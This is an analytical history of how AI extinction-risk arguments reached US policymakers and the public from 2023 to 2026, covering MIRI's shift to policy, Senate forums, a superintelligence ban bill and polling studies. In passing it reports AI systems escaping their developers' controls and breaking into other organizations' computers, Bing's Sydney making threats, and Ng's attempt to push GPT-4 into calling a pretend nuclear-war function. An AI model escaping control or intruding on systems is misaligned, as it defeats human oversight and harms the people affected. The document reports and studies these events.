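Bourgon's ultimate goal was close to the one in TIME. He too wanted governments to explore gathering the most advanced AI chips into a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. But he offered senators steps that a committee could draft, several of which would make sense to someone who thought extinction unlikely. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, twice and did not quote Yudkowsky.

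Bourgon's proposal did not include airstrikes either. He expected export controls to make it essentially impossible for countries outside the coalition to train such systems. He did not say what the coalition should do about a country that learned to make its own chips, the kind of case that had led Yudkowsky to write about bombing data centres. Leaving out that case made the proposal easier to discuss, but any government that tried to enforce a lasting halt would eventually have to decide how to respond to such a country.

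The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that attendees described a clear divide among the panelists who spoke to the senators, with some convinced of the threat from AGI and others doubtful that anyone would build it soon. At the ninth forum, on national security and held the same day, panelists discussed investing in AI to keep up with China.

Andrew Ng, who had opposed the six-month pause, was one of the sceptics at the doomsday forum. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng (2023) described how he had recently tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate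 change. Ng concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping people out while pursuing a badly specified goal was vanishingly small.

His experiment is fair evidence against the view that a chatbot would take such an instruction literally. It doesn't address Bourgon's concern, which was about much more capable systems. Bourgon had already told the senators that present systems were not an existential threat. Still, a senator with no technical training had heard two experts reach opposite conclusions and had no obvious way to choose between them.

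The *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. The first, which nobody at the forum would have had to change their mind to accept, is that AI has unimaginable potential if people manage it properly and poses both immediate and long-term risks if they don't.

### MIRI puts policy ahead of research

MIRI still found the forum encouraging. In January 2024 Bourgon published the institute's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which cites Schumer's question as evidence of a level of interest that MIRI would not have predicted at the start of 2023. He explained that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. After two decades spent mostly on research and on building a community of potential researchers, the institute now put policy and communications first.

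MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it from reckless or malicious users. Its communications work was meant to serve that aim by explaining the danger openly to a broad audience. Research would continue, partly to support policy and communications, but Bourgon expected it to have a lower priority.

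If governments were unwilling to impose a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or to stop the whole field indefinitely, should leaders later decide that they had to. Much of what Bourgon requested from the Senate would form part of such a switch, because a government has to know where chips are before it can turn them off. An off switch is a much smaller commitment for politicians than a halt, because they can support it without agreeing that the danger is imminent. Its weakness is that leaders who wait for proof of danger will use it too late if Yudkowsky is right that a laboratory could cross the threshold to lethal AI without noticing.

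MIRI gave three reasons for the change:

1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. This made it more plausible to them that developers could build an AI capable of destroying the world with few new ideas, or none.
2. The public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and reacted fairly sensibly. Bourgon gave the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME essay as examples.
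3. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading companies had publicly taken the risk of extinction seriously. This helped to shift the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in public debate without being dismissed out of hand.

All three developments favoured policy over research. Better models suggested that there was less time to solve alignment, and a more receptive audience suggested that governments might be persuaded to provide more. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, though the mean was 14.6 years and one person said 52. Since MIRI thought that alignment might take generations, it had good reason to look for a way to delay AGI.

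MIRI was not optimistic about getting that delay. Bourgon wrote that its policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. He thought early precedents might become useful if people grew more alarmed later, for example after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that he doubted a smaller disaster would help, and Bourgon's plan depended on Yudkowsky being at least partly wrong about that.

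MIRI reorganized to fit its new strategy. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that Nate Soares had moved from chief executive to president, and that two new senior employees, Lisa Thiergart and Gretta Duleba, were managing research and communications. As a tax-exempt charity, MIRI could push for particular laws only to a limited extent, so it worked with organizations that were freer to do so.

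### Objections to the change

One objection appeared in a footnote to the update, signed "Lisa", evidently Thiergart. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but otherwise thought it was best at research and should hire more people to do experiments. She wanted the research to address questions that regulators needed answered, such as how to write safety standards and what to measure. She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and that MIRI was better placed to supply those than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than substantial regulation over the next one to three years.

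Her proposal addresses the disagreement between Bourgon and Ng over what the evidence showed, which the Senate forum had made obvious. More public appeals by either of them would not have settled it, but better experiments might have. However, such a research programme takes years, and companies may be reluctant to act on the results if doing so would mean losing their lead.

Some readers outside MIRI feared that its change of direction would discourage work on alignment. One commenter on the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter argued that the failure of so few people was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved, and compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry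 light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Alignment might likewise be solved suddenly, perhaps within ten years, but only if people kept trying, and general hopelessness could stop them. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research.

The comparison with Einstein shows that a stuck field can start to advance very quickly, but not how often this happens, because we remember the breakthroughs and forget the problems that never had one. The worry about discouragement is stronger, and it doesn't depend on optimism. A halt is useful only if people do something with the time. Another footnote in the update records that Soares shared the view Yudkowsky had explained to Patel, that people should become smarter before they attempt alignment. A young researcher who believed them would have little reason to enter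 the field. It is unknown whether many were put off.

Someone else warned that if MIRI told the public alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then appeared to make progress, people would stop believing its other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. A person replying on MIRI's behalf said that the institute was not relying on this claim alone, but wanted to keep making it because it was true and because so much depended on it. They added that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. MIRI's case for a halt therefore still depended on a technical forecast, even though the institute had moved into politics.

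### Attention without a halt

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States also announced its AI Safety Institute. These measures could help governments find out what companies were building, which an off switch would require, but none of them stopped anyone from training a larger model.

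After the December forum, Schumer wanted Senate committees to start writing legislation early in 2024. Thiergart's doubts about quick results proved justified, at least in Congress. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

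Yudkowsky and Soares published the argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book's admirers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeared on the podcast of American Compass, a conservative policy group, in *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*. Although holding up a book commits a politician to very little, the range of people willing to be associated with this one suggests that the argument had not become partisan.

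The term that Schumer reportedly used behind closed doors reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a public panic after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and, in a post that drew more than 110 million views, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who had collected Sydney's threats in 2023 and now led an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

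That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that had much in common with MIRI's demands. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office justified the bill mainly by recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' controls, so those events influenced it at least as much as Yudkowsky's reasoning did.

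The bill goes further than MIRI in one respect, since MIRI wants a halt to last only until people can proceed safely and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. It is also weaker in that development of advanced systems short of superintelligence could resume under the new rules. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* covered a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on legislation to pace AI development, and reviewed OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

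## How much the chatbots, Yudkowsky and others each changed

Schumer's question about p(doom) and the exchange at the White House show that the argument had reached some powerful people by the end of 2023, but they are poor evidence about everyone else. Pollsters asked the public about AI and extinction several times that year, and researchers tested how people respond to particular warnings, including Yudkowsky's TIME essay. The results give some idea of how far opinion moved and when, which helps separate the possible causes.

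### Naming AI without a prompt

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, began asking Americans an open question: which three events could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable? It counted people as aware of the risk from AI if they named AI, robots or computers, but not if they wrote only "technology".

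About 6.9% named AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory mistakenly calls this 178% growth. The April figure is 178% of the December figure, so the rise is 78%.

Some of that rise could be luck, because the samples were small. The percentages fit 24 people out of 350 in December and 43 out of 350 in April. The standard error of the difference between two such shares, p₁ and p₂, is

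√( p₁(1 − p₁)/350 + p₂(1 − p₂)/350 )

which comes to about 2.2 percentage points. The observed rise is 5.4 points, so the true rise was probably between 1 and 10 points. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large in about one pair of surveys out of 70. Awareness very likely went up, but it may have grown by only a tenth or it may have nearly tripled.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter warned that its users are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and said researchers should reweight the answers to correct for this. The bias affects the results of each survey more than the change between them, since both drew on the same pool.

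The Observatory has since repeated the question three times:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The latest figure comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported incidents with rogue AI systems may have caused the most recent jump. Each survey had about 300 people, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the two later, larger rises. Awareness rose by about 5 points in the months of Sydney, GPT-4 and the TIME essay, and by about 19 points between April 2024 and 2026.

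Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected that someone could know the claim about AI and still think three other causes more likely, and that a ranking doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. The author accepted both points but doubted that they made much difference. Asking for probabilities has its own problem, because many people give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no such risk from AI. The survey therefore measures how readily people think of AI when they think of extinction, not how many agree with Yudkowsky.

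The December survey also came after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what people thought beforehand, but a British series of polls can. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase ...* (2023), 5% of Britons in 2016 chose robots or AI as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 7% did in February 2022. By early June 2023 the figure was 17%, and no other cause had gained. Yet Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

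### Seven warnings, fifty people each

In April 2023 the Observatory also tested seven news items on Americans, with a separate group of 50 for each. Participants answered the extinction question before and after reading or watching one item. The Observatory recorded "higher awareness" if someone named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. It also asked participants to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century and to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

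| Item | Higher awareness | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky's essay in TIME | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Another TIME essay, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 points | 1.3 |
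| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's essay raised the mean extinction estimate most, but groups of 50 are too small to rank the items. The difference between 52% and 48% is only two people, and its margin of error is about 20 points either way. The gap between the Economist and Fox News is also weak evidence. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own, but seven items make 21 pairs, and about one pair would reach that level by chance if all the items worked equally well. For the extinction estimates, if individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for guesses of this kind, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 8 points, and Yudkowsky's lead over CNN and CNBC was only 2 points.

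The design also tends to exaggerate every effect, because there was no control group. People who have just read that AI may kill everyone and are asked the same question again can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and the article has at least reminded them of AI. The count of "higher awareness" also ignores people who move AI down their list, so careless, inconsistent answers can only raise the total. A group that read about something else would have shown how much of the 48% came from these causes.

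The Observatory had run a similar study in December 2022, with ten surveys of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Between 26% and 64% of each group showed higher awareness, averaging 40%. The material included CNN and CNBC items about warnings from Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018. If old warnings worked about as well as new ones, the main change in 2023 was that more people came across a warning. The comparison between the two rounds is rough, but it is safer than the absolute figures because both rounds share the same faults.

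In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the items also raised the share who said that labs should pause for six months, from 24% to 39%. The share was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC interviews, both of which argued for that pause. Yudkowsky's essay and the CNN interview did most to raise people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on the subject, by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of those people might vote against a pause.

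Later researchers have used somewhat better methods, with mixed results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey of about 570 people that included ten arguments for AI risk and a control. Its organizers called it small and scrappy and found the results very confusing.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest test of MIRI's present message. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them.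 Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

This audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, may have felt some pressure to agree, and filled in a survey that the speaker helped to write. Ten experts are also far too few to show that knowledge makes people less likely to be persuaded by the argument. But an argument plausibly has the most effect on people who haven't heard it, and in early 2023 most of the public hadn't heard this one.

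### What national polls asked in 2023

National samples were larger, but the answers depended heavily on the question.

| Date | Pollster | Question to American adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Monmouth | How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 55% very or somewhat |
| 3 April | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI might wipe out humanity? | 46% very or somewhat |
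| April | Rethink Priorities | Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | 4% chose AI |
| April | Rethink Priorities | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| April | Rethink Priorities | How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | 28% a fair amount or more |
| 20 November | YouGov | Same as on 3 April | 43% very or somewhat |

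The Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed 805 adults by telephone at the end of January, after ChatGPT's release but before Sydney or any of Yudkowsky's interviews that year. It found that 55% were worried about AI, up from 44% in 2015. Concern had grown before Yudkowsky began speaking to large audiences, but nobody can tell how much of the increase came in the two months after ChatGPT's release rather than in the seven and a half years before it. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, which counts slightly against the idea that news about ChatGPT caused the worry.

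On 3 April, a few days after the pause letter and the TIME essay, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and 46% were concerned. Critics pointed out that earlier questions in the poll had mentioned the letter's fears, so YouGov asked a new sample of 1,000 with those questions removed or placed later, and the result was again 46%. AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. But only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, which is inconsistent with 46% being concerned about one cause of it. YouGov noted that naming a particular cause seems to make people more worried.

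Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The gap may reflect age rather than chatbot use, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and frequent users were probably younger on average. But Monmouth had found in January that older people were more worried, so neither poll's subgroup results are strong evidence.

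Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polled 2,444 adults in April and weighted their answers to match the population, thought that "concerned" was ambiguous. It could mean that someone thinks extinction is likely, thinks it would be bad, or feels anxious about it. When the organization asked about these separately, most people worried little. Far more Americans accepted something like the first step of the doom argument than its conclusion. In the poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, but only 9% thought the same of extinction by AI within ten years.

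YouGov's November figure is the most useful for dating any change in concern, because YouGov had asked the same question in April. Concern did not rise over those seven months. The Observatory's series also shows little or no change in the year after April 2023.

### What the chatbots explain

The timing suggests that the chatbots contributed to the change. Yudkowsky had published nearly the same argument in June 2022 and had talked to Sam Harris's large audience in 2018, but neither drew a response close to that of 2023. By late January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of products such as ChatGPT, and in the Observatory's April surveys at least 80% of each group knew ChatGPT by name. The Observatory attributes the growth in awareness to the surge of media coverage around ChatGPT's release. MIRI also cites that release in explaining why many groups became willing to discuss extinction.

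The chatbots also contributed to most of the other possible causes. ChatGPT gave the Bankless hosts their subject, and GPT-4 was the limit set in the pause letter. If OpenAI had offered its models only through an interface for programmers for another year, TIME probably would not have published Yudkowsky in March 2023, and a thousand people probably would not have signed a letter that month.

But people don't learn from using a chatbot that it might lead to their extinction. Reporters spent the first two months writing mostly about cheating, jobs and false answers, and many people who laughed at Sydney drew no conclusion about superintelligence. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post that cites Bing's early behaviour, welcomed the prospect of further scares because they could shift the debate, but warned that the AI safety community could easily waste the chance. On this view,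 a scare makes people ready to listen, but somebody still has to make the argument. Awareness jumped in 2026 after AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers, which is consistent with this view, although by then far more people were making the argument.

### What appeared only after Yudkowsky spoke

Some things clearly depended on Yudkowsky. Before his TIME essay, no leading magazine had published a demand for an indefinite worldwide halt enforced by military power. The pause letter of the same day was much milder. Without the essay, Doocy would probably still have asked the White House about the letter, but not whether "literally everyone on Earth will die". The reception of the essay and the Bankless interview also contributed a good deal to MIRI's turn to the public.

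It is much less clear that public concern depended on Yudkowsky. In April, 46% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned, but this followed several weeks of news about the pause letter, GPT-4 and Bing, and most of them had probably never heard of him. In the Observatory's test, Russell, Marcus and an Economist item did about as well as he did. The groups were small, but the result suggests that other people could have supplied the warning. Altman had already talked about "lights-out for all of us" in January.

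Yudkowsky's style may also have been better suited to raising alarm than to winning support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an Oxford master's dissertation that tested messages on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised people's sense of the risk the most, but convincing people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. Yudkowsky was good at conveying fear, but he told people that he expected governments to refuse and everyone to die.

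His indirect influence is harder to judge and may have been larger. Some of the people who gave warnings in 2023 had learned about the problem in the community he had built. But the idea that a superintelligence might destroy humanity is older than his work, and scientists could reach it independently, so it is impossible to know who would have given the same warnings without him.

### Hinton, Bengio and one sentence

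On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had already said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His change of mind was therefore partly due to progress in AI, including the models behind the chatbots.

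At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures.

To MIRI, Hinton's and Bengio's public statements seemed pivotal in getting people to take extinction more seriously, including in the machine-learning field, and it gave the one-sentence statement similar credit. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so it had good reason to credit him instead, which makes its judgment fairly persuasive. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award for the methods that made modern AI possible, so critics who had dismissed Yudkowsky for having no degree couldn't dismiss them in the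 same way.

Company leaders could sign the statement because it contained no probability, no account of how AI might kill people, and no call for anyone to stop. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the mean was about 16%. Someone who put the chance at 5% could sign in good conscience and still think Yudkowsky's 99% absurd. The statement made extinction a respectable subject, but it committed the signatories to very little of the argument for doom.

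In July, 70% of voters agreed with the same wording in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) also reported that 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. But Elsey and Moss polled Americans for Rethink Priorities on 2 and 3 June, just after the statement came out, and estimated that most adults still did not actively worry about AI. Both findings can be true, since people can agree that something should be a priority without giving it much thought.

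YouGov's April poll tested how famous supporters affected opinion on an AI pause. It asked a random third of the sample whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, without mentioning who backed it, and 57% did. Another third first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 61% supported it. The last third also read the critics' arguments, and 60% supported it. With about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be chance.

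The signatures probably mattered more to people who had to justify taking the subject seriously. Doocy opened his question at the White House with them, and Bourgon quoted Hinton rather than Yudkowsky to the Senate forum. That would also explain why elite discussion of extinction kept growing after May 2023, while YouGov's and the Observatory's figures for the public barely changed.

### Companies and donors

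Some critics say the subject got this attention because it helps AI companies. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI products sound enormously powerful, attracts investment, and lets executives discuss a hypothetical future instead of the harm their products are already doing. Three chief executives signed the May statement, so companies did help to spread the message.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the critics may have cause and effect reversed. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, and the resulting acceleration made more people fear for humanity. The paper adds that companies' communications show strong concern about immediate harms, because those affect their brands. The reply doesn't rule out opportunism, since a chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and also enjoy controlling it.

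Self-interest explains some of the speakers' warnings much better than others. It can explain why executives were willing to mention extinction and why business reporters covered it. It fits Hinton less well, since he left a senior job at one of the leading AI companies. It doesn't explain why the most extreme warning came from Yudkowsky, whose plan to shut down every large cluster of AI chips would have ruined the leading companies.

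A related suspicion concerns donors such as Open Philanthropy, which is close to the effective altruism movement and had given MIRI millions of dollars. In the summer of 2023 the Washington Post published an article on how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the article quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

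Donors had been paying for this work for years before 2022, while the general press mentioned it only occasionally. Their money can explain why trained speakers, organizations and written arguments were ready when reporters came looking, but it can't alone explain the timing. Groups with a stake in the subject, including the Observatory, the AI Policy Institute and MIRI, also produced much of the survey evidence, which is a reason to rely more on Monmouth and YouGov for the trend in public opinion.

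### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people can care about both, and about the connections between them. It draws on the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a reason to study extinction, but it doesn't settle whether talking about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

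Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed each treatment group five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity, a source of immediate harm, or a benefit. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. A control group saw no headlines.

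The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. These effects are fairly small, but they are better evidence that such warnings work than the Observatory's larger figures, because Hoes and Gilardi had a control group. However, reading five headlines is much weaker exposure than reading a whole essay.

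Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too. In the second, they rated the impact of such harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not replicate it. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

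Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that extinction is a poor subject for rousing the public. They asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four short ones. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also note that search volume for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the May statement.

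This method shows only which messages people prefer, so the extinction message could come last and still move some of them. A one-line message may also affect people differently from a three-hour interview. The panic that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 suggests that warnings of extinction can alarm people, at least when they come from inside a leading company. But extinction did not displace more ordinary worries in either this study or Hoes and Gilardi's.

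These experiments studied individuals, who can worry about two things at once, but newspapers, foundations and legislatures have limited space, money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the survey results don't rule this out. The displacement was limited in the Senate, at least, where Schumer devoted one of his nine forums to doomsday scenarios.
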